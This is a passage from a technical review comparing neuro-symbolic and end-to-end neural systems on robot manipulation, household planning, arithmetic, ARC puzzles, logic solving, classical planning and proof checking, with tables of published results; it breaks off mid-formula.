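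The neuro-symbolic system received links between block arrangements, which contained much of the puzzle's structure. π0 had to infer that structure from images and movements. The neuro-symbolic system also needed a detector trained to find these particular blocks. Matching snapshots requires no knowledge of planning, but it would take longer in a cluttered workshop, where arrangements rarely repeat exactly.

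Newer methods need less human labeling. In *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026), a vision-language model writes the PDDL rules from one demonstration, a task description and a list of action names. The method averaged 93.3% success on engine maintenance and household tasks, compared with 78.3% for a planner based on a vision-language model.

The π0 results may also understate what the model can do. The official fine-tuning script applied a conversion meant for absolute positions, but the recorded actions were already relative movements. Duggan and colleagues report that turning the conversion off did not change the overall pattern. However, such a problem would mainly affect precise movement, where π0 most often failed.

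### Grasping or planning

A single move needs no plan, so the first row of the table compares only how well the systems handle blocks. Errors compound over the moves of a game, as they do over the digits of a long sum. If failures are independent, π0 should complete $0.87^7$, or 38%, of three-block games and the neuro-symbolic system $0.99^7$, or 93%. The actual scores were 34% and 95%. The 12-point difference in handling single blocks would therefore account for about 55 of the 61 points separating the systems on complete games.

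The close match is partly luck, because π0's failures were not independent. Many of its games ended after the first 4 of 14 steps (picking and placing count as separate steps), and it completed most of the games that got past that point. But Duggan and colleagues attribute most of the failures to inaccurate movement rather than a wrong order of moves. π0 often retried a missed grasp and missed again.

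Symbols may have improved the handling indirectly, since the learned rules determine which objects' positions a controller receives. In earlier experiments by Lorang and colleagues, the method's controllers outperformed purely neural ones at stacking cubes. All the systems did about equally well at loading or unloading a pallet with a forklift, a task with one object and nothing to plan. A designer could get much the same benefit without a planner by specifying which objects' positions the controller receives.

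The order of moves mattered with four blocks, because moving them to the right-hand area starts with putting the smallest block in the middle, rather than on the right as with three. π0 seemed to repeat the movements of the three-block game, so it would have failed even if it had handled the blocks perfectly. For the neuro-symbolic system, the fourth block only made the planner search longer. Its 78% success rate is somewhat below the 86% expected from its single-move accuracy.

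The copy of π0 with a perfect plan made the same mistake on four blocks. Told to put the block in the middle, it carried the block toward the right and succeeded only when it happened to drop it on the way. It was also worse than the end-to-end version at single moves. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the end-to-end version had partly memorized the three-block game, while the copy with the plan had movements that were harder to learn because each command covered a range of blocks and positions. The result surprised them because π0's developers had found that dividing long tasks into steps helped.

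Replacing only the neuro-symbolic system's planner with a neural network, while keeping its controllers, would show how much the planner contributes. Lorang and colleagues ran a similar comparison. One of their baselines used a neural network to choose subgoals and separate controllers that, like those in their neuro-symbolic system, received positions relative to the gripper. It failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi, even with 500 full demonstrations, while the neuro-symbolic system solved the puzzle after a few demonstrations of single moves. This is better evidence that the planner helps than the comparison with π0, although the baseline's controllers lacked the filter that removes irrelevant objects. The baseline's planning network was also trained from scratch, and a pretrained model may plan much better. GPT-5, given pictures of the start and the goal, wrote an optimal plan for 84%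 of Duggan and colleagues' puzzles.

### Newer robot models on a real tower

π0 dates from 2024, so its failures may say little about current robot models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, tested newer ones on a real four-disk Tower of Hanoi with pegs, where the arm has to fit each disk over a peg. One was π0.5, π0's successor. Another was Cosmos Policy, which predicts future video as well as actions. A third, V-JEPA 2-AC, searches for movements that should bring the scene closer to a goal image.

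Their own system, VQ-WM, searches over states that it has learned from images. A pretrained network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the system selects a limited set of these lists as landmarks. It chooses them by how easily its controller can get from one to another. If $\hat z_k$ is the predicted state after $k$ calls to the controller, the distance from state $z$ to landmark $z'$ is

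$$d(z,z')=\min\{k:\lVert \hat z_k-z'\rVert\le\epsilon\}.$$

A network learns which landmarks can follow each landmark, and breadth-first search finds the shortest sequence of landmarks to the goal. The controller then moves from landmark to landmark, using the camera to correct its errors.

Xu and colleagues trained the systems in two ways. In the first, the training data contained complete solutions to the six test puzzles. In the second, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy trained on pieces of play no longer than five moves and were then tested on the 15-move puzzle. The scores are average progress through the task.

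| System | Single move (%) | Full puzzle, trained on solutions (%) | Full puzzle, trained on short play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 23 | 3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 100 | 76 | 5 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with hand-picked subgoals | 94 | | 27 |
| VQ-WM | | 99.6 | 100 |

The newer end-to-end models have narrowed the gap on familiar puzzles. Cosmos Policy was about 24 points behind VQ-WM after training on complete solutions, while π0 had been 48 points behind in average progress on its familiar three-block game. The gap has not narrowed on puzzles longer than those in training, where progress of 3% or 5% is less than one correct move out of 15.

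Poor grasping is a less likely explanation here than it was for π0, because both models passed every single-move test after training on full demonstrations. But Xu and colleagues did not test single moves after training on short play, so less reliable handling may have contributed. Like the planner-guided π0, V-JEPA 2-AC had the right plan but could not carry it out reliably. It completed only 27% of the puzzle, even with images of every intermediate stage.

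VQ-WM is neuro-symbolic only in a broad sense. It finds plans with an explicit search procedure, but its landmarks have no names and it has no written rules. Its advantage on longer puzzles therefore seems to come from searching over reusable states, whether or not people can read them. Success also depends on the choice and number of landmarks. In a simulated version, success peaked at about 90% when the system chose landmarks by how easily the controller could reach them, and at 40% when it chose them by ordinary distance between the lists of numbers. With too few landmarks, different arrangements of disks shared the same landmark, and the system could not carry out the resulting plans.

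### Adding a plan to a vision-language-action model

A symbolic plan can also guide a VLA instead of replacing it. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small model called VLA-Adapter. A fixed grammar splits an instruction into steps, so "put the bowl in the drawer and close it" becomes picking up the bowl, placing it in the drawer and closing the drawer. The VLA receives the original instruction along with the current step. A small network estimates when a step is finished, but for picking and placing, the system moves on only if a rule is also met. For example, it can't leave a "pick" step unless the gripper has closed around something.

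Both systems trained on five demonstrations of each task in LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. NS-VLA scored 76.5% on LIBERO, compared with 71.2% for VLA-Adapter alone. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera position, wording and other features of the same tasks, they scored 51.8% and 45.4%. The neuro-symbolic system was again no less accurate on the familiar tasks. But the two systems lost almost the same amount of accuracy on the changed tasks, 24.7 and 25.8 points, so most of NS-VLA's advantage there was already present on the familiar ones.

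Much of this advantage may come from more reliable training. The largest gain was on LIBERO's long tasks, which chain several steps, where NS-VLA scored 42.0% and VLA-Adapter scored 29.3%. But VLA-Adapter's results on these tasks varied widely across three training runs, averaging 29.5% with a standard deviation of 25.6 points. Those figures are consistent with one run at zero and two at about 44%, close to NS-VLA's three-run average of 45.3%. If so, the plan would have helped mainly by preventing a failed training run rather than by improving reasoning.

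Tests that removed individual parts of NS-VLA support this interpretation. On the long tasks, removing the component that tracks the plan during use lowered success from 40.6% to 38.0%. Removing a stage of practice in the simulator lowered it to 28.2%. VLA-Adapter gained nothing from similar practice because it completed no tasks in 640 attempts and so had no successes to learn from.

On a real robot arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and VLA-Adapter in 40. NS-VLA led by 20 percentage points even on tasks that only required picking something up. Those tasks have a single step, so the plan cannot help during use, and the lead on them must come from training or chance.

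In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) combine π0.5 with a task graph that records which steps must come before others. So far they have tested only a visual cue that marks the relevant spot in the camera image, not the task graph. In handling surgical instruments, the robot completed 25 of 25 steps with the cue and 20 of 25 without it. All five failures were placements in the wrong container.

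### A planner with pretrained perception

The usual trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar tasks does appear in one comparison with π0.5. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system from pretrained models and a planner, with no robot training data. A vision-language model identifies the objects and turns the instruction into a symbolic goal, such as `On(crackers, tray)`. Other pretrained networks estimate distances and possible grasps. The planner lists sequences of actions that would reach the goal, then searches for one the arm can carry out without a collision. If a can blocks the crackers, the planner finds a longer sequence that moves the can first.

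The comparison model was a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of robot. The two systems attempted 28 kinds of tabletop task, some in simulation and some on real robots.

| Type of task | TiPToP: successes | π0.5: successes |
|---|---|---|
| One object, no distractions | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Other objects in the way or nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instruction needs interpretation ("the largest toy") | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
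| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

TiPToP was 12.5 points behind on the simplest tasks and 42.5 points ahead on tasks with several steps. If the simplest tasks are treated as familiar and those with several steps as unfamiliar, which is only roughly accurate, TiPToP would break even when about 23% of tasks are unfamiliar.

TiPToP's loss on simple tasks comes largely from one task, putting a banana in a bin, where it failed all 10 times and π0.5 succeeded 9 times. Without that task, TiPToP would lead by 22 to 18. TiPToP approximates each object by a shape without hollows, which suits a can but not a banana, so the loss has little to do with planning. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced 31 of 55 failures to grasping, 13 to wrong shapes, 6 to the vision-language model and only 5 to the planner. Unlike π0.5, which watches continuously, TiPToP looks at the scene once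 and then carries out its whole plan, so it can't retry when an object slips.

End-to-end models also do well when they have plenty of training data from the setting where they are tested. On MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated household tasks, TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of attempts at picking up and placing objects. The best VLA trained on data from the same family of simulators scored 60.1%, though TiPToP did better at placing one object next to another, by 38.0% to 28.7%. Among models without such training, the best scored 41.3% and π0.5 scored 13.6%.

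### Household tasks without grasping

In the robot experiments, differences in movement make it hard to see what planning contributes. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* by using two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, in which an action such as "open the fridge" is a single command. Their agent first explores the rooms with a vision-language model and records the relevant objects and their locations as facts. It then plans with PDDL rules that the researchers supplied. The language model can propose only actions whose preconditions hold, so it can't propose putting an apple in a closed fridge. A tree search compares possible continuations by how close they seem to come to the goal.

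The agent needed no training on these tasks. With open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, it completed 94.5% to 99.5% of the tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld. When the 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5, chose each action directly from the images, it completed 62.5% in VirtualHome and 26.9% in ALFWorld.

Albinhassan and colleagues also tested several planning methods using the same recorded facts and the same 27-billion-parameter model. This ruled out differences caused by perception or by a controller dropping objects.

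| Planning method | VirtualHome (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Language model with extended reasoning | 59.0 | 16.9 |
| Only allowed actions, no search | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Search, any actions | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| Search among allowed actions | 99.0 | 95.5 |

On ALFWorld, rules and search together added 80 points, while either alone added less than 20. This is much cleaner evidence for symbolic planning than the results with π0. But part of the advantage comes from knowledge, because the PDDL rules specify exactly when each action works, which the language model alone had to infer.

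Gemini-3-Flash, a stronger model that chose actions directly from images, narrowed the gap on the easier tasks. It completed 91.0% of the VirtualHome tasks, 8.5 points below the best neuro-symbolic result, but only 50.8% of the ALFWorld tasks, 47 points below. Successful plans in VirtualHome had at most 8 actions, while some in ALFWorld had 30. Most of the neuro-symbolic agent's few failures came from exploration. In one case, it overlooked a fork that blended into a tabletop and did not record it.

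## Language models that answer directly or write code

In household planning tests, Albinhassan and colleagues ran one language model both on its own and under explicit rules. The same choice exists for any problem given to a language model. The model can reason to an answer in words, or it can translate the problem into a program, a logical formula or a planning problem, which a Python interpreter, a logic solver or a planner then runs. As with visual programming, using the same model both ways makes the comparison cleaner.

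### One sum in words and in code

Suppose a factory makes 24 bolts an hour for 17 hours, and inspectors reject 39 of them. How many good bolts are there? A model that answers in words might write that 17 × 24 is 408 and that 408 − 39 is 369. A model that answers in code writes

`print(17 * 24 - 39)`

and the interpreter prints 369.

Suppose the factory instead makes 48,613 bolts an hour for 7,294 hours, and inspectors reject 815,276. Only the numbers in the program change, and it prints 353,767,946. A model that does the long multiplication in words has to work out 20 one-digit products instead of 4, plus the carrying. If it gets each product right 99.5% of the time (an invented figure) and makes no mistakes in the additions, it gets the smaller multiplication right 98% of the time and the larger one 90%. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes 400 products, and it gets the answer right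 only 13% of the time.

Writing code removes the errors that grow with the size of the problem, but the model can still mistranslate the question into code. If it takes the 39 as bolts rejected every hour, for example, it writes `17 * (24 - 39)` and the interpreter returns −255. A misreading of this kind is about as likely with small numbers as with large ones.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested program-aided language models (PAL), in which a model writes code and an interpreter runs it. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, OpenAI's Codex got 72% right by writing Python and about 66% by reasoning in words. When they replaced the numbers with much larger ones, accuracy fell to about 61% with Python and to little more than 20% in words. Writing programs therefore improved accuracy by about 6 points on the original problems and about 40 on the altered ones. The interpreter multiplies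 large numbers as reliably as small ones, so the 11 points lost with Python presumably came from Codex writing worse programs when the numbers looked odd. These results are dated, because Codex could not reason at length as current models do.

### Writing the rule or drawing the answer

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. A typical puzzle shows two to five pairs of colored grids, each no larger than 30 by 30. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. An attempt fails if even one cell is wrong, but the solver gets two attempts.

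A network can solve an ARC puzzle by writing the rule as a program and running it (induction) or by outputting the new grid directly (transduction). Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison of the two in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They began with 100 hand-written Python programs, each of which solved one ARC training puzzle and could generate new input grids for it. They then used language models to mutate and recombine these programs into 100,000 new puzzles. Finally, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on the same puzzles, one to write the program behind each puzzle and the other to predict the output grid.

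At test time, the program writer has an advantage that the grid predictor lacks, because it can check its work. It samples many programs $f_b$, runs each on the example pairs, and keeps the answers of those that reproduce every example:

$$\mathcal{F}=\{f_b(x_{\text{test}}) : f_b(x_{\text{train}})=y_{\text{train}}\}.$$

If no program fits ($\mathcal{F}$ is empty), the combined system uses the directly predicted grid. NQG-T5 has a similar fallback, in which T5 answers whatever the grammar cannot parse.

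| Training data and computing budget | Program (%) | Direct grid (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles described by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| 100,000 puzzles described by GPT-4 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 26.5 |
| Largest dataset, large budget | 38.0 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| Small budget, public puzzles | 14.0 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Small budget, private puzzles | 4 | 18 | 19 |

Neither method was consistently better, and they solved mostly different puzzles. In the second row, the combined system almost certainly solved no puzzle that both of its halves failed, so at most about 7.5% of the puzzles were solved by both methods. That is fewer than half of those the program writer solved. Li and colleagues repeated the training with many random seeds to check whether this difference was due to chance. The program writers solved much the same puzzles as one another, as did the grid predictors.

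Which method does better depends on the kind of concept. On ConceptARC, a related collection in which each puzzle illustrates one idea, programs did better at counting, and direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Counting takes one line of Python, whereas a shape's orientation is easy to see but awkward to define. Direct prediction did better on ConceptARC as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest that the strength of programs is combining several ideas, which these puzzles don't require.

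The comparison in the third row is less controlled than those in the first two. Its dataset included 100,000 examples that were only for the grid predictor. The grid predictor's 43.0% also depends on test-time training, in which the network adjusts its weights on the examples given in each puzzle, and on re-ranking its answers. Without both, it scored 29.1%. The program writer needed 20,000 samples per puzzle to reach 38%, and its score fell by more than half with a few hundred.

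A program can also fit every example but implement the wrong rule, as about 9% of the programs that passed the check did. This error is the counterpart of a reasoning shortcut, and only more examples or a vote among many programs can expose it. A vote would have produced the right answer for about half of the affected puzzles, because most of their passing programs gave that answer.

None of these results measure a loss of accuracy on familiar data, because every ARC test puzzle is meant to be new. The closest thing to a test of increased difficulty is ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 version whose puzzles combine more steps and apply rules that depend on context. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, reviewed 82 approaches and found that program-writing, neuro-symbolic and purely neural systems all scored a third to half as high on it as on the original. They interpret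 this as a limit common to all three. Part of the explanation is that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 deliberately chose puzzles that resist brute-force program search. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that systems that use programs lose less accuracy as puzzles get harder.

Combining direct answers with programs has improved scores more reliably than choosing one method over the other. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, states that the best entries using only one method scored about 40%, and that every leading entry used both. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program search with no neural network that scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24.0%, it reached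 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer scores. The winner of this year's contest scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and four teams passed 85%. One strong entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), clearly takes the program-writing approach. Several copies of an open language model wrote and tested transformation programs in separate workspaces, then another agent inspected the solutions and revised the output grids. The system scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard, running offline on four modest graphics processors. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training, so the score can't be attributed to the programs alone.

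When a program fails, running it shows which example it got wrong, and a strong enough model can use that to revise the program and try again. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes such refinement loops as the central theme of that year's progress, but they aren't exclusive to code. Test-time training uses the same loop to improve a network's weights from one round to the next.

### Passing logic problems to a solver

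A program written for an ARC task can be checked against the task's examples, but a logic problem in ordinary language usually has none, so a bad translation into formal logic can go unnoticed. Suppose a text states that Anna is Ben's mother and asks whether Ben is Anna's child. A model might translate this into the fact `Mother(anna, ben)` and the question `Child(ben, anna)`. A solver would report that the answer doesn't follow, because the translation omits the rule that a mother's offspring is her child. A model reasoning in words supplies that rule without a prompt to do so.

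In LINC, a 2023 system by Olausson and colleagues, a language model translates each sentence into first-order logic and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. On ProofWriter, whose sentences come from templates, LINC with GPT-4 as the translator was 26 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 reasoning in words. On FOLIO, whose sentences were written by people, the two were about equally accurate. The prover was the same on both datasets, so the translation step probably explains why LINC had no clear advantage on FOLIO.

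Few studies count translation errors, and the clearest counts come from small models, such as the one that wrote unreliable formulas for Chen and colleagues' shape rule. Larger models translate better, but *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) still lists wrong formulation as one of three systematic failures when frontier models use solvers, along with answering without calling the solver and overriding its result.

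Direct reasoning has improved so much that a solver can add little on many puzzles, as GPT-5.6-Sol's results on ComplexityWorld's written records showed. Any errors in translating the puzzles for the solver would reduce even that small gain.

### Planning in words

For several years, planning was the standard example of something language models could not do. The usual test was Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. The tasks in PlanBench, a common collection of Blocksworld problems, have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, but models up to about 2024 often failed even these.

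*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much larger tasks, with 45 newly generated for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models received each task in PDDL, the planning notation that the robot systems also used, and had to write a complete plan without tools. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan.

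| Domain, 45 tasks each | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting patterns on a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
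| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (picking up tools on the way to a job) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model, solved 11 more tasks than the best planner. GPT-5 matched LAMA, an older planner that solved 204. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so most of this ability appeared within about one generation of models.

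The totals hide a division of labor like the one in ARC. The language models were far ahead in Spanner and Childsnack, where a short routine repeats, and far behind in Rovers. Someone who picked Gemini for the four domains where it does better and Scorpion Maidu for the other four would solve 279 tasks, 34 more than with Gemini alone. (That is a little generous, because it uses the results to make the choice.)

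Gemini's reasoning shows that it often solves Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from scratch. This strategy works for 5 blocks or 400. It makes plans longer than necessary, but length didn't count against a plan. Scorpion Maidu has no such strategy for Blocksworld and must search. Gemini still has to carry out every step correctly. To get a 200-step plan right half the time, a model can make a mistake on only about one step in 290. The frontier models produced several valid plans longer than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for an elevator problem.

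The largest of these tasks may not be out-of-domain, because nobody outside the companies knows what plan lengths were in the models' training data. Tong could separate in-domain from out-of-domain shortest-path problems for language models, and the models consistently failed on the out-of-domain ones. For frontier models, in-domain losses and out-of-domain gains in accuracy are hard to define unless an experimenter introduces a change that is certainly new to the models.

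Corrêa and colleagues tested one such change by replacing the name of every action, property and object with a random string. This leaves the problem's structure intact and makes no difference to a planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the original names and 231 with the scrambled ones. Scorpion Maidu, a planner, solved 11 fewer tasks than Gemini in-domain and 3 more out-of-domain, so it would be the better choice only if more than 79% of tasks had scrambled names. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and was behind the planner both times.

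In its reasoning, Gemini also regularly recognized four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure despite the scrambled names. It lost 7 tasks in total across those four domains and 7 across the four it never recognized, which suggests that any memory of the recognized domains did little to raise its score.

*EvoPlan* (2026) reports that weaker language models planning directly still solved 0% of Blocksworld tasks with misleading or random names. The EvoPlan system, which plans through PDDL with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, solved 99.7% with ordinary names, 74.0% with misleading ones and 78.7% with random ones. The planner can't have caused those drops of more than 20 points, so they must come from the language model's part of the work. Corrêa and colleagues' results show that the 0% result reflects the particular models and prompts used, not a limit on planning in words.

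However, their comparison does not test translation, because both sides received correct PDDL, which someone has to write in ordinary use. The household agents of Albinhassan and colleagues also had part of this work done for them. Researchers supplied the action rules, and a fixed parser took each goal from the benchmark's symbolic annotation. With that help, even the agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion-parameter model acting directly from images. Albinhassan and colleagues cite similar findings by He and colleagues (2025), whose vision-language models were much better at writing PDDL for a planner than at planning directly. Those models' main weakness was missing some relations between objects.

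The clearest remaining argument for planners is that they need much less computing power. They typically solve a task within seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Classical planners are also still far better when the plan has to be the shortest possible, since a language model cannot guarantee that.

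### Proofs with and without a formal language

Mathematical proof has gone through a similar change. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems, taking up to three days on some of them. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six within the contestants' time limits. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, and human graders marked the results. At this level, models no longer need a formal language to find proofs, but checking proofs without a human reader still requires one. Kong and colleagues point to BFS-Prover-V2, which has the Lean kernel check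 each step of its search and proves 95.1% of miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, while the best single attempt by another model, Kimina-Prover, succeeds on about 53%. The 42-point difference overstates what Lean contributes, because BFS-Prover-V2 gets many attempts and the two provers also differ in other ways. The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question.

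### Does certainty need a solver?

Kong and colleagues defend symbolic methods on grounds other than accuracy. Their argument applies to problems, such as scheduling and checking compliance with regulations, where someone can write down the hard constraints, checking an answer is easy compared with finding one, and a wrong answer has serious consequences. For these problems, they argue, a system that is usually right is different in kind from one whose every answer has passed a check. Even if average accuracy is 99.9%, a user can't tell from that figure whether a particular answer is correct.

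The main evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a network trained to satisfy logical constraints, solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, like those in its training data, but only 3.2% of harder puzzles with 17 to 34. AKOrN, the best neural solver discussed, reached 89.5% on the harder puzzles, but only by generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each. NeurASP, in which a network reads the digits and a solver completes the puzzle, satisfied the constraints every time after training on 25 examples.

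The 100% result is weaker than it sounds because it holds only for the digits as the network reads them, which may differ from those in the picture. NeurASP was also given the rules, so its score mainly confirms that Sudoku solvers work. Kong and colleagues anticipate the objection about the rules and reply that supplying them is intentional, because specifying a constraint is easier than learning it.

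They propose a simple design for getting the best of both. A network $f_\theta$ suggests an answer, a checker tests it against the constraints $\mathcal{C}$, and a solver $g$ takes over if it fails:

$$\hat y=\begin{cases} f_\theta(x) & \text{if } f_\theta(x) \text{ satisfies } \mathcal{C},\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the full version, the checker first identifies the errors, such as two 5s in row 3, and the network can try several times to repair its answer. Every answer the system returns has either passed the checker or come from the solver, so it can't break the constraints. With AKOrN as the network, the solver would handle about 10.5% of the harder puzzles.

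Sudoku is not a strong case for this arrangement. Kong and colleagues report that the network takes about 10 milliseconds and a modern solver about 0.04 milliseconds on the hardest puzzles. If the digits are already in symbolic form, it would be simpler to skip the network and run the solver on everything. The design makes more sense where solving is slow, as in planning delivery routes with time windows. Neural methods for that task once produced infeasible routes 38.2% of the time, and now do so 0.03% of the time after up to ten rounds of repair.

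Another of their examples doesn't meet their own standard. GPT-4 raised its score on a set of programming problems from 80% to 91% by revising its code in response to tests it had written itself. Passing such tests doesn't certify a program, as the remaining 9% of failures shows.

The objection they take most seriously is that larger models will learn to satisfy constraints without help. They answer that GPT-5 solved only 33% of the challenge set in Sudoku-Bench, a collection designed to test creative reasoning about constraints. GPT-5 is now several generations old, and planning in words improved quickly, so that figure is weak evidence about the best current models. They say a purely neural system would refute their view if it broke constraints less than 1% of the time on a preregistered set of unfamiliar problems, with no solver or explicit checker and no constraints built into its design.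 None of the planning results comes close to showing that. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of 360 tasks, although the planners also failed on many of those.

Coverage and precision, the measures that explained NQG's results, are also useful for comparing planners with language models. A classical planner that fails returns no plan, so its precision is 100% even though its coverage was 65%. A language model that fails may return an invalid plan that looks valid. After VAL rejects the invalid plans, Gemini's precision is also 100%, and its coverage is 68%, slightly higher than the planner's. The checker provides the certainty, regardless of how the plan was found. Direct reasoning can therefore catch up with solvers at finding answers, but Kong and colleagues are still right that someone who needs a guarantee needs a symbolic check.

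The guarantee also covers only the constraints the checker is given. Kong and colleagues blame wrong formulations on careless tool use, but their own design takes $\mathcal{C}$ as given, and a checker with a mistranslated constraint would certify wrong answers as correct. They answer the objection that real constraints are messy by arguing that partial certification is better than none. In drug discovery, for example, a system can enforce the known rules of chemical bonding exactly and leave toxicity to a network's estimate. That seems reasonable, provided users know which parts of the answer the system checked.

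### When the model decides whether to run code

Current models often have a code interpreter and use it without being told when. This makes it hard to tell which kind of system is being tested, as with ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of ARC. It consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, and the score depends on how few actions an agent needs compared with people.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presented Schema, software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard setup and 95.4% with Schema. Writing programs may not explain the whole gain, because Zeng and colleagues also reran the games that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.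 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of the model's low score to forgetting. Letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories tripled its score, and neither setting involves writing programs. Tripling 13.3% gives only about 40%, so the programs, the reruns or both probably account for the rest of the gain.

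ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a partly private set of games when it could carry forward only its own notes, and up to 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning. The notes were full of private shorthand, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a plan for a game with extending arms. This is close to a program, but the network read the notes and worked out what to do without an interpreter to run them. If models are classified by where the answer comes from, this one is end-to-end, even though it writes in symbols.

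In a third setup, Astra could run code, which changes its classification. Without being told to build a planner, it wrote a route finder for a maze game with guards, then added modules for handling combat, tracking moving patrols, and comparing its predictions with the game's actual behavior. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and keeps them separate from the comparison with people, who had no code interpreter.

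An average over such runs can mislead in either direction, because a model tends to write code when a problem is hard. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80 easy questions directly and gets 95% right, and writes code for 20 hard ones and gets 70% right. Code then appears 25 points less accurate, even if the model would have solved only 30% of the hard questions without it. To measure the effect of code, an experimenter has to assign the method, as Li and colleagues did with their two copies of Llama, or switch the tools off, as Corrêa and colleagues did.

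Recording which answers involved code doesn't always show whether the solver or the network produced them. Two of the failures that Kong and colleagues list occur after the model has a solver available: it may state a result without calling the solver, or it may call the solver but reject the correct answer as implausible and give a different one. A log of the second case would suggest a neuro-symbolic system, although the answer came from the network.

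## Why the cost and the gain arise

A neuro-symbolic system's lower accuracy on familiar data and higher accuracy on unfamiliar data may have different causes or the same one. The system might lose accuracy on familiar data because its recognizer misreads pictures, and gain accuracy on unfamiliar data because its executor can add numbers of any length. A better recognizer would then remove the loss and keep the gain. A single cause could produce both if the end-to-end model learns a pattern from the training data that holds in familiar data but not in unfamiliar data, and the neuro-symbolic system has no access to that pattern. The neuro-symbolic system would then do worse than the end-to-end model on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data.

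### A cue that stops working

Suppose a system has to answer yes or no about an object, and both answers are equally common. The object's shape determines the answer, but the system reads the shape correctly only 80% of the time. The object's color is a spurious cue that agrees with the answer 90% of the time in training.

An end-to-end network can use both color and shape. If their errors are independent, the two signals disagree on 26% of the pictures, with the color right on 18% and the shape reading right on 8%. The network therefore does best by always following the color, which gives it a score of 90%. A system that can use only the shape scores 80%. If the color becomes random, the network drops to 50%, while the shape-only system still scores 80%.

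Let $a$ be the accuracy of the shape reading, $c$ the reliability of the cue in training and $c'$ its reliability on unfamiliar data. Then

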